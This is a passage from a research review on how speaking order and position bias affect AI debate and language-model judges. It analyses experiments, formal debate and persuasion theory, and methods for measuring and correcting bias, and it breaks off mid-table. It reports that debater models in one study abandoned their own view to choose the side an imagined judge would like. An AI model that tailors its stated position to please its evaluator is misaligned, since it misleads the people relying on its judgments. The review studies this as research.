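Carro and colleagues (2025) counted wins by position, a more direct test. Their debates concerned 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models debated in every pairing: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

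Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates, two per question, with each model opening once. If position made no difference, the second debater should have won about 145 of them. It won significantly more in five of the six pairings. Carro and colleagues describe these five results as highly significant, but they plot the win counts without listing them. With 290 debates, about 163 wins, or 56%, would pass the usual 5% threshold, so a result can be significant even if the effect is small. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so its greater skill may have outweighed any effect of position.

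The questions had no answer key, so nobody can say whether the second debater's extra wins made the verdicts better or worse. A more basic problem is how the debaters got their sides.

The prompts show that the debater who chose a side always spoke first, and the opponent had to take the other side. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with the model's own beliefs. One judge was described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The openers often abandoned the side they believed in and chose the one the described judge would like. But the judge that decided the debates never received the description and was instructed to be analytical and objective.

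This matters because the judge seems to have favored one side of each question regardless of which models were arguing, picking the same side in 85.9% of sequential trials on average. On some questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, one side was also much easier to defend. If the first debater took the weaker side to suit an imaginary judge, the second could win even if speaking second gave it no advantage.

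Carro and colleagues argue that their design rules this out because each debater argued both sides and opened at least once. But the same is true of debates 1 and 2 in the table above. If both models choose the same side, that side opens both times, so each side opens once only if the models choose opposite sides.

By a rough calculation, side choice alone could give the second debater a significant advantage. Suppose position has no effect and the judge's preferred side wins 85.9% of the time. If the first debater chooses the side the judge doesn't prefer on 60% of questions, the second debater wins 0.6 × 0.859 + 0.4 × 0.141, or about 57% of debates. That is 166 wins out of 290, which would be statistically significant. The true share is unknown because Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs beforehand.

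The study's published data could help settle whether side choice explains the second debater's wins. On questions where the two models chose opposite sides, each side opened one debate and spoke second in the other. If the second debater still won clearly more than half of those debates, side choice could not be the reason. Until someone checks this, the study is weak evidence that speaking second helps.

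The two formats in this study are hard to compare for the same reason. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question, so the formats differed in how debaters got their sides as well as in which arguments each debater read. The models' persuasiveness ratings were mostly similar in the two formats, but the two lowest-rated models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed places. GPT-4o rated higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash with simultaneous turns and slightly lower with sequential turns.

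### People who favoured the first speaker

Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people. They wrote debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an account of the facts, then each made an argument, then each gave a rebuttal. The 369 participants each read one debate and decided who was guilty.

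The experiment mainly tested rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding, which moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The difference by speaking order was larger. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 people read those debates.

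The second speaker in these debates did not get an extra reply. Liu and colleagues told the model writing each rebuttal to answer a fixed statement of the opponent's accusation instead of the opponent's actual words, and neither side answered the other's rebuttal. The debates therefore resembled simultaneous turns that everyone read in the same order, so the result applies only to reading order.

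Even so, it's hard to know whether order caused the difference, because the debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The table gives accuracy for each story. The figures for people cover the 242 whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed. The figures for models combine the verdicts of six language models on the same debates. The team collected those verdicts to check that the tricks could influence a judge.

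| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 51% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 34% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 71% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 56% |

People's accuracy differed by 22 points between the last two stories, even though both had the same speaking order. That gap is as large as the whole difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to order. If two of the four stories were chosen at random to have the culprit's accuser speak first, they would be the two easiest stories, as they were here, one time in six. The reported *p*-value, below 0.001, accounts for the number of participants but not for there being only four stories.

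Some evidence suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. The stories came from a website where readers vote on each suspect. Among readers who voted on the real culprit, 82% said guilty for the quarterback story and 88% for the trophy, but only 66% for the briefcase and 58% for the necklace, so each speaking order had one easier and one harder mystery. This evidence is limited because the website's readers had the full story, while the participants had only the facts that the two sides chose to present.

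The models' verdicts were right 43% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 63% of the time when the accuser spoke second, the reverse of the human pattern on the same texts. Over all the debates, people chose the first speaker 61% of the time, while the models chose the second speaker 60% of the time. The difficulty of the stories could explain both results only if the same two stories were easier for people and harder for models. That is possible, but it is at least as plausible that people and models respond differently to speaking order.

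People and models also received the debates differently. Participants had to open the speeches one at a time, although they could return to earlier ones, while the models got the whole debate in one input. The participants had never read the story, so they first learned about the case from the first speaker. They may have fitted everything afterwards into that speaker's account, as the story model of jury decisions would suggest. The belief-adjustment model doesn't explain the human result, because it predicts a recency effect for a short series of complex items like this one.

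Liu and colleagues could properly test the effect of speech order with few changes. The speeches in each stage don't depend on each other's wording, so the researchers could swap the speeches and show the judge every story in both orders.

### When the speakers also vote

In some systems, the models discuss a question and then vote on the answer themselves, with no separate judge. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models answered multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds, each reading everything the others had written so far. The majority of their final answers became the team's answer.

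Xu and colleagues measured influence on the questions where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed when working alone and the team ended up with one of their two answers. The team adopted the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Team accuracy over all questions was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Speaking first therefore went with 21 points more influence but only 2.3 points more accuracy. The influence comparison covered about 45% of questions, so the shift affected roughly 9% of all questions, and the stronger model was wrong on some of those.

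When debaters answer in turn, only the first answers without having read anyone else's answer. If the two weaker models go first, they may already agree by the time the stronger one answers, and it must then either join them or be outvoted. If the stronger model goes first, both weaker models read its answer before giving their own.

Xu and colleagues also varied how readily the last speaker yielded to the others. When they prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable, its influence rose by 9.6 points and team accuracy by 1.6. When they prompted it to be more agreeable, its influence fell by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1. So at least part of the disadvantage of speaking last seems to come from the last speaker conforming to the others.

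In most debates before a judge, an opening argument might impress the judge but can't win over the opponent, because the debaters may not change sides. Carro and colleagues (2025), for example, used prompts that explicitly forbade conceding. The first-speaker advantage in a voting team is therefore more relevant to a panel of judges who discuss a case together than to the debaters who argue it.

Even within a voting team, speaking first and being read first can have opposite effects. Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who had models write their views independently and varied only the order in which the other models read them. The views read later had more influence.

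### How the results could fit together

The studies differ in who decides, whether the last speaker gets an extra reply, and whether speakers can change their own answers.

| Study | Who decides | Does the last speaker get an extra reply? | Can speakers change their answers? | Who appears to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Model judges | With sequential turns | No | Average accuracy cannot show this |
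| Carro and colleagues (2025) | A model judge | Yes | No | Second speaker |
| Liu and colleagues, people | Human judges | No | No | First speaker |
| Liu and colleagues, models | Model judges | No | No | Second speaker |
| Xu and colleagues | The speakers | Yes | Yes | First speaker |

Model judges may favour whatever they read last, people may favour whoever introduces the case, and models in a voting team may conform to answers already given. This is one reading that fits all five rows, but the studies behind the first two claims have serious confounds, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

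A sequential debate also mixes the effect of reading order with the effect of the extra reply, and a designer would want to know each separately. Suppose the extra reply raises the second speaker's win rate by 11 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. Human judges who otherwise choose the first speaker 61% of the time would then choose each speaker equally often, so the format would look fair. Model judges who otherwise choose the second speaker 60% of the time would choose that speaker 71% of the time, and the same format would look badly biased.

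A researcher can first measure the effect of reading order by running simultaneous debates and swapping the order in which the judge reads the arguments within each round. The next step is to run sequential debates in all four combinations of model and side. Any advantage the second speaker has beyond the reading-order effect comes from having read the opponent's latest argument and having one more reply. A designer who uses only sequential turns sees the total advantage and can't tell which part to correct.

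### Simultaneous debate with both reading orders

Because of their earlier result, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used only simultaneous turns in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of true and false claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, so this study, unlike the earlier one, had an answer key. Each copy wrote three arguments of no more than 100 words. The researchers then swapped the order of the arguments within each round, so that every debate existed in both orders.

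Human participants chose a claim, read one debate about it, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy instead of debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about each topic, which helps explain the low starting point. Accuracy after the debate was still modest, since guessing would give 50%.

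Each person read the debate in only one order. Using both orders balances any preference for the first or second position across the group, but an individual verdict could still depend on the order. The experiment also had no sequential condition, so it can't show whether people would have gained more or less if the debaters had written in turn.

Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows how accurate six of them were before and after reading the debates, when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

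| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human participants and more room to get worse. For a closer comparison, Carro and colleagues (2026) also instructed the judges to hold a correct or mistaken general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant gains. The other three proprietary models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no significant change. The paper's title is too sweeping, because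 debate did help some of the model judges. However, a model instructed to hold a belief may give it up more or less easily than a person who really holds it.

The researchers also tried panels of judges, where the problem that Xu and colleagues found could recur. After reading a debate, the model judges on a panel discussed it in three rounds, writing simultaneously so that none spoke first. They also reversed the order of the judges' statements between the first and second rounds, which gave every judge the same average place in the transcript. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority still changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority yielded to the majority 53.8% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Simultaneous turns can remove the first speaker's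 advantage, but a judge who reads that the others disagree may still conform. Among people, the largest gain came from voting without discussion, with majority verdicts rising from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it.

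## What a right of reply adds in theory

Experiments on turn order can't easily isolate the value of a reply, because reading order and extra turns also affect the results. Formal models can isolate it, but their results differ. In one, the listener makes fewer errors when one debater can answer the other, while in another, extra rebuttals add almost nothing. The results differ mostly because the models allow different amounts of evidence in a single argument.

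### A listener with time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, treated a debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed debaters. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each weekday saying which of two television channels was better. The listener wants to know which channel won more days. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have all five reports, but the listener has time for only two. Each debater can cite only reports that favour their own side and can't lie about them.

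Each of the five days can have one of two outcomes, so there are 32 possible cases. Before the debate, the listener fixes a rule for who wins. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that give the wrong answer in the fewest cases when both debaters play as well as they can.

Suppose only Alice speaks, and she cites two reports. If any two are enough, she wins wrongly whenever she has exactly two good days, which makes 10 errors. The listener makes fewer errors by requiring both reports to come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. If Alice has three good days, at least two must fall in the same group, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly only when she has exactly two good days and they form a permitted pair, which makes four errors.

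If Alice and Bob each cite one report simultaneously, the best rule results in five errors. Under this rule, the days form a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and Bob wins if his day is next to Alice's. When Alice has exactly three consecutive days, she cites the middle one and Bob has no neighbouring day to cite. But in ten of the cases, each debater has to guess what the other will cite. Each is then equally likely to win, so on average the listener is wrong in five of the ten.

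If Bob hears Alice's argument before choosing his own, the best rule makes only three errors.

| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he cites |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Alice wrongly wins when her only good days are either Monday and Tuesday or Wednesday and Thursday. She wrongly loses when they are Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

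Reducing the errors to three requires both a change in speaking order and a rule that takes account of what Bob knew when he replied. If the listener let Bob hear Alice first but kept the circular rule, Bob would win all ten uncertain cases, five of them wrongly, and the total would still be five errors.

### Why the same reply can win or lose

Under the sequential rule, Wednesday's report is a winning answer to Tuesday's but not to Monday's, although all the reports are equally informative. Suppose Alice cites Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday. He would have cited Tuesday if that report favoured him, so his answer reveals that it favours Alice. In one equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the listener puts the chance that Alice is right at 75%. If Bob answers Monday with Thursday or Friday, the listener is certain that she is right, because he would have cited Tuesday or Wednesday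 if he could.

This gives the listener a good reason to care about order. Suppose the listener applies the table to whoever speaks first. If Alice opens with Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, Alice wins. If Bob opens with Wednesday and Alice answers with Monday, Bob wins. The listener hears the same two reports both times, but the second speaker chose theirs in response to the first. A researcher who only compared the verdicts might call this an order effect, although the listener is using the order as evidence. The principle that order should make no difference is safest when the debaters wrote their arguments independently.

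People seem to have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how they would answer Tuesday's report, and about 69% thought Wednesday's report would be a better reply than Thursday's. Another 62 were asked to answer evidence about education in Amsterdam, and 78% chose evidence about Brussels over evidence about Manila, Cairo or Mexico City. These answers concern what sounds persuasive, so they don't show that listeners reach the truth more often this way.

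The best sequential rule is also hard to put into ordinary language. Glazer and Rubinstein tried a simpler one for five cities, two of them in the Far East. Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule makes seven errors, while a one-speaker rule that uses the same grouping makes four. A listener who only counts arguments makes 15 errors on average, because with one argument on each side, that listener has to toss a coin in 30 of the 32 cases. An AI judge may behave more like this listener than the ideal one unless its instructions explain what a missing reply implies.

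A reply becomes more valuable if Alice can make claims without proving them. Suppose she names three days that she says favoured channel A, and Bob wins if he can produce a report showing that one of them didn't. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the listener makes no errors under this rule, despite reading at most one report. They left it out of their main comparison because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. The rule works only if Bob hears Alice's list before choosing his report. If he had to choose in advance, and Alice had two days that favoured A and bluffed about a third, he would catch her only one time in three.

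### Which claims need a reply

Complexity theory extends this idea to much larger questions. It sorts questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. In the results below, the judge works in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters, usually called provers, have unlimited computing power.

The blog post *Complexity Class of the Week* (Computational Complexity, 2002) illustrates the class S2P with two lawyers who each submit one written argument without seeing the other's. A question belongs to S2P if the side that is right always has an argument that wins against anything the other side might submit. Formally, if the answer is yes, the yes side has an argument *y* that makes the judge say yes for every opposing argument *z*. If the answer is no, the no side has a *z* that makes the judge say no for every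 *y*.

For example, suppose the question is whether the shortest route from London to Edinburgh through 50 given towns visits Leeds before York. Each side submits a route, and the judge bases its answer on the shorter one. If there is a single shortest route, the side that is right can submit it, and the other side cannot submit a shorter one. The dispute over the averaging function doesn't need a reply either, because the code is fixed and Bob can point out the empty list without reading Alice's defence.

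Now suppose Alice claims that some program of under 50 lines does a task correctly on every input. If she is wrong, every such program fails on some input, but there may be no single input on which they all fail, so Bob needs to see her program before he can look for an input that breaks it. Claims of the form "there is an *x* that works for every *y*" make up the class Σ2P, which corresponds to one argument followed by one reply. Σ2P contains everything in S2P and probably more. Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S2P*, considers it unlikely that S2P contains even all the questions that Σ2P shares with Π2P, the corresponding class in which the other side goes first.

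If the debaters alternate publicly for many rounds, a suitable judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on this result. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. At each step she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob challenges the half with the false count.

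| Disputed range | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 15 isn't prime. The same procedure takes 30 steps for the numbers below 2^30, about a billion. But if Bob had to choose in advance which number the judge would check, Alice could hide her error at any of the ten non-primes below 16, and he would find it one time in ten.

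This result requires many rounds but not sequential turns. If the judge ignores Bob in odd rounds and Alice in even ones, a simultaneous debate can reproduce an alternating one in twice as many rounds. In theory, then, simultaneous writing is the biggest disadvantage in a debate with only one round.

### Private questions

In a refereed game, the judge exchanges private messages with each debater. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) cites two results by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian. With one round of private questions and answers, the judge can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can settle exactly those in EXP, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time. A single private round can therefore do as much as a long public debate, even though neither debater sees the other's answer. If the judge's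 random choices are public, the class for the longer games shrinks from EXP to PSPACE, according to *Class Description*, a reference entry on refereed games.

A very long simulation shows why privacy might help. If Alice can write out its state at any step, she can publicly announce the state at the halfway point and Bob can challenge one half, as with the primes. She can't do this if each state is a table too large to write out. The proof for EXP uses arithmetisation, a technique that turns a computation into polynomials and that *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* traces to earlier work on proofs with one prover. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a judge can test a huge table by asking for its value at one random point. If Alice knew the point in advance, she could prepare a false table that was correct there.

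Extra rounds can also reduce how much the debaters have to send. Kol and Raz designed protocols for checking a computation whose longest chain of dependent steps has length *d*. With *r* rounds, communication grows as *d*^(1/*r*), apart from factors that grow much more slowly. If *d* is a million, this term is a million for one round, a thousand for two and a hundred for three. These protocols rely on exact calculations, such as evaluating a polynomial at a random point, that have no obvious equivalent in an ordinary-language argument.

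### When rebuttals add nothing

*Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Glazer and Rubinstein about turn order. In its model, several senders try to influence a decision-maker by designing experiments, which can reveal anything from nothing to the whole truth. Nobody knows the truth beforehand, the senders can't falsify results, and everyone knows what everyone else wants. The decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule. When senders move in turn, each sees the earlier designs before choosing its own.

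Li and Norman found that, for almost all preferences, sequential persuasion is never more informative than simultaneous persuasion, because a sender who expects a response may hold back. Suppose a sender would benefit from revealing a little more, but a later sender would respond by revealing everything. The first sender may then prefer to reveal nothing. With simultaneous moves, nobody can respond, so the sender reveals the extra information.

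Extra rebuttals added little in this model. A sender gains nothing from moving more than once, except possibly an advantage from moving first, because they can reveal in their last move anything they could have revealed earlier. Li and Norman point out that real arguments can carry only so much information, and suggest that this limit may be why courts and debates allow several rounds. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener faces such a limit.

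The comparison also depends on what simultaneous senders can do. Li and Norman assumed that these senders don't randomise their choices and can make their experiments depend on one another's in any way. If the experiments are independent, sequential persuasion can be more informative than simultaneous persuasion. Two language models writing simultaneously can't adapt their evidence to each other's, so the independent case may be closer to their situation.

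Turn order may matter less in a debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu, 2021) shows that when two such sides move in sequence, there is always an equilibrium in which the truth comes out. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that when they move simultaneously, most such conflicts reveal the truth in every equilibrium. If the decision-maker's uncertainty helps one side, the other does better by revealing everything.

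That argument fails when the senders have too few experiments to choose from. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, the first sender alone would move the decision-maker's belief from 50% to 25% or 75%, and the second alone would move it to 26% or 74%. When the two compete, each chooses an almost uninformative experiment to spoil the other's plans, and the belief stays between about 47% and 53%. A debater that can't find or present the decisive evidence might be in a similar position, so competition alone doesn't guarantee an informative debate.

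### Imperfect debaters

All these results assume that the debaters make the best possible moves, and the benefit of a reply can disappear quickly when they don't. In the television example, suppose Bob sometimes replies by picking at random from the reports that favour him, and Alice takes advantage of this. The sequential rule becomes worse than the one-speaker rule once Bob does this more than about one time in eight. If he always did it, the listener's expected errors would rise from 3 to nearly 11.

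Long debates are more fragile because a debater can lose track of the lie with one mistake. In the prime-counting debate, if Bob challenges a half where Alice's count is correct, he can no longer expose her. If he has a 95% chance of choosing correctly at each step, he has only a 21% chance of getting through 30 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, that chance is 74%.

A winning argument may also be too hard to find. Fortnow proved that finding the unbeatable argument in an S2P dispute is as hard as a broad class of search problems, which appears to be much harder than deciding which side has one. A debater could therefore work out that it is right but be unable to produce the argument that would prove it. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest, but admitted this was "far from a solid argument".

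A right of reply is still clearly useful when the debater can reliably find a refutation and the judge can check it. If Bob reads Alice's program and finds an input that breaks it, the judge can run the program on that input. This works even if Bob plays imperfectly in other ways.

### Judges affected by order

The PSPACE theorem proves that for every question in the class, there is a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. It doesn't prove that any particular language model or person is such a judge. The judge must also accept that one refuted point can decide the debate. Irving and colleagues worried that someone who found one of Bob's points convincing might keep believing it after Alice had shown that another of his points was misleading.

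*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) replaces the ideal judge with one that moves only part of the way from its current belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, moves halfway with each update, and receives two pieces of evidence, each 75% reliable. If both support the claim, it ends at 70% when it considers them together and about 73% when it updates after each. If they conflict, it stays at 50% when it considers them together. When it updates after each, it ends at about 51% if the supporting evidence comes last and 49% if it comes first.

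These differences are small, but they could decide a close case, and a sender can make them larger by sending more pieces. Conclusive evidence moves this judge only to 75% the first time, but sending it again brings the judge to 87.5%. Azrieli and Das proved that a sender can gain from such sequences in many standard settings, including one where the sender and the judge want the same outcome. They studied only settings with one sender, so their results don't show what happens when an opponent also sends such sequences.

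Order effects do the least damage when a debate ends in a check the judge can perform reliably. Whether 15 is prime doesn't depend on who spoke last. In the prime-counting debate, the judge can also forget the earlier rounds as long as it remembers the count in dispute. But when the judge has to weigh arguments, giving Bob a reply also puts his argument last, and a judge like the one Azrieli and Das describe will then lean slightly towards him, whether or not he is right.

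## Showing both claims side by side

When a judge receives both claims in one input, the main remaining order effect is position bias. Researchers have a simple model of it, several ways to measure it and several ways to reduce it. A separate question is whether the judge should compare two answers or score each one alone.

### How a pairwise judge works

A pairwise judge receives a task, a criterion and two answers labelled A and B, and picks the better one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt, which told the judge to check both answers against each formatting requirement in the task and then reply with A, B or, for a tie, C. The prompt also told the judge to avoid position biases and ignore length. Such warnings don't seem to be enough. Tripathi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT models out of their experiments partly because of a pronounced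 position bias.

To check for bias, a researcher runs the prompt again with the answers swapped. The researcher then has to convert the second verdict back to the original labels, because "A" now refers to the answer that was "B" in the first run. If the judge replies "A" both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

The usual swap test reverses the order of the two answers but always labels the first one A, so it can't show whether the judge prefers the first position or the letter A. To separate the two preferences, a designer can label the first answer B in half of the runs.

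Swapping a debate takes more preparation, because an argument that mentions "Debater B" stops making sense once the labels change. Khan and colleagues therefore kept letters and names out of their debaters' prompts. They had to run each interactive debate twice, because human judges often addressed a debater by name or letter.

### A model of position bias

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a model that goes back to a 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Let *d* be the log-odds that the judge would choose answer A if position had no influence, and let *b* be the judge's bias towards the first place. The log-odds of choosing A are then

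d + b when A comes first, and

d − b when A comes second.

A negative *b* means the judge favours the second place. Suppose *d* = 0.5, a mild preference for A, and *b* = 1. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns log-odds of x into a probability.

| Arrangement | Log-odds for A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| A second | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Average of the two probabilities | | 0.60 |
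| No position bias | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The judge leans towards A when the log-odds are positive and towards B when they are negative. In the example, the preferred answer changes with the order because *d* + *b* and *d* − *b* have opposite signs, which happens whenever *b* is larger in size than *d*. If *d* were 1.5, the log-odds would be 2.5 and 0.5, and the judge would lean towards A in both orders.

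A judge with a constant bias should therefore change its verdict mostly on close pairs. This fits a finding cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is strongest when the two answers are similar in quality.

The average of the two probabilities, 0.60, is slightly below the unbiased 0.62, and the shortfall grows with the bias. If *b* were 3, the average would be 0.52, and a judge with a real preference for A would look almost indifferent. Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem. The average of 1.5 and −0.5 is 0.5, which is *d*, and half their difference is 1, which is *b*. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that this still works when the judge can declare a tie. Testing only one order can't separate *d* from *b*, because log-odds of 1.5 could mean a strong preference with no bias or a mild preference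 with a strong bias.

The model assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every pair, which is only roughly true. Khan and colleagues found that when swapping changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, the judge was less confident on average, but still over 98% confident in 25% of cases. A judge that is 98% sure of opposite answers in the two orders has a *b* of at least 3.9. The less confident reversals imply a much smaller *b*.

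### Measuring the bias

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. It can mislead when the judge's verdicts are partly random. An unbiased judge that chooses A with probability 0.62 will give different verdicts 47% of the time when it judges the same pair twice, whether or not the answers are swapped. In the example with *b* = 1, the two verdicts differ 58% of the time, which isn't much more. The direction of the disagreements shows bias more clearly. The biased judge picks the answer shown first both times in 51% of trials and the answer shown second both times in 7%, while for the unbiased judge the two outcomes are equally common.

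Another common measure, used when every pair appears in both orders, is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. Researchers should leave ties out of that share, because counting them would make a judge with no preference seem to disfavour the first position. This measure can also miss biases that cancel out, since a judge that favours the first position on half the questions and the second on the rest would score zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports something similar for two older models on 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of them, which was not statistically significant, but it showed a significant position effect on 24 individual questions.

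### Randomising, swapping and calling a tie

The remedy that takes the least compute is to pick the order at random and ask for one verdict. Judging both orders takes twice as much compute, and the designer can then either average the two results or treat disagreement as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the tie rule. The table shows what each method would do in the example, where the judge has an underlying preference for A and draws each verdict at random using the probabilities above.

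| Method | Judgments per pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | A wins 82% of the time, B 18% |
| Random order | 1 | A wins 60%, B 40% |
| Both orders, average the probabilities | 2 | A scores 0.60 every time |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 2 | A wins 31%, B 11%, tie 58% |

Randomising the order stops the bias from helping either answer on average, but each verdict still depends on the order. If the judge always gave the likelier verdict, a random order would give each answer in this pair an even chance of winning.

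The tie rule makes fewer mistakes because it produces no winner in more than half of the trials. B wins only 11% of the time. If each tie counts as half a win, A's average score is again 0.60, so the rule makes the score steadier without changing its average. The rule may be useful to a designer who can send ties to a person, but it removes the training signal from many close pairs.

A tie of this kind also differs from one that the judge declares. In the example, the judge prefers A but its bias hides the preference, whereas a judge that replies "C" rates the answers as about equally good. A designer who records both as "tie" can no longer tell an ambiguous pair from a biased judge. Forcing the judge to choose A or B doesn't solve this, because Zhang and colleagues show that the designer then can't tell from the results how often the answers were really equal.

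Another option is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Cai and colleagues prove that this doesn't require judging every pair twice. Suppose that a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Write s(A), s(B) and s(C) for the judge's underlying scores. The log-odds for the first answer in each pair are

s(A) − s(B) + b,

s(B) − s(C) + b, and

s(C) − s(A) + b.

Adding the three cancels the scores and leaves 3*b*. With real verdicts, the designer needs many such comparisons, because each verdict shows only which answer won, not the log-odds behind it.

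Cai and colleagues tried this on human preference data with five order-sensitive judges. When they swapped only 5% of the pairs, a method that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting people's preferences, while the method that estimated each judge's bias remained stable. That method still assumes each judge has one constant bias, and Khan and colleagues found overconfident reversals that call this assumption into question.

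### The dispute over judging both orders

In 2024, two teams disagreed about whether to judge each debate twice, once in each order. Khan and colleagues found position bias in all their model judges and used both orders for every debate. Kenton and colleagues tried both orders as a check and found no significant change in mean accuracy and only a minor reduction in variance. They concluded that placing the correct answer at random was sufficient.

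The two positions can be reconciled. According to Kenton and colleagues (2024), the other team's single-order runs always put the correct answer first. A judge that favoured the first place would have seemed more accurate than it was, and judging both orders would have corrected this. Kenton and colleagues had already randomised the placement, which gives the same expected accuracy as judging both orders, however biased the judge is. (They also generated new debates for the reversed order, which could have changed the accuracy but evidently had little effect.) Their result therefore doesn't show whether the bias was small. Their judges often showed position bias, more so in debate than in other protocols.

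Randomising the order is usually also the better use of money when estimating an average. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input and is right 80% of the time. A designer with a budget for 2,000 judgments could judge 2,000 pairs in random order or 1,000 pairs in both orders. If swapping the order flips 17% of verdicts, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points with random order and 1.1 points with both orders. Judging both orders gives a more precise estimate only if the flip rate exceeds 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

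The calculation assumes that more pairs are available, and it applies only to averages. When each verdict matters, as in training, a second judgment can reveal errors that randomising does not remove.

### Position bias in recent judges

The judges in both 2024 studies are now obsolete. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine developers in March and April 2026. They report that earlier studies had found flip rates of 25% to 50%. Among the 16 judges whose flip rates they measured themselves, the median was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

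The table gives results on MT-Bench for seven of the judges. Position bias is the distance between the first position's share of wins and 0.5, so a bias of 0.192 means that one position, either the first or the second, won 69% of the time. Agreement is Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Position bias | Agreement with experts |
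|---|---|---|
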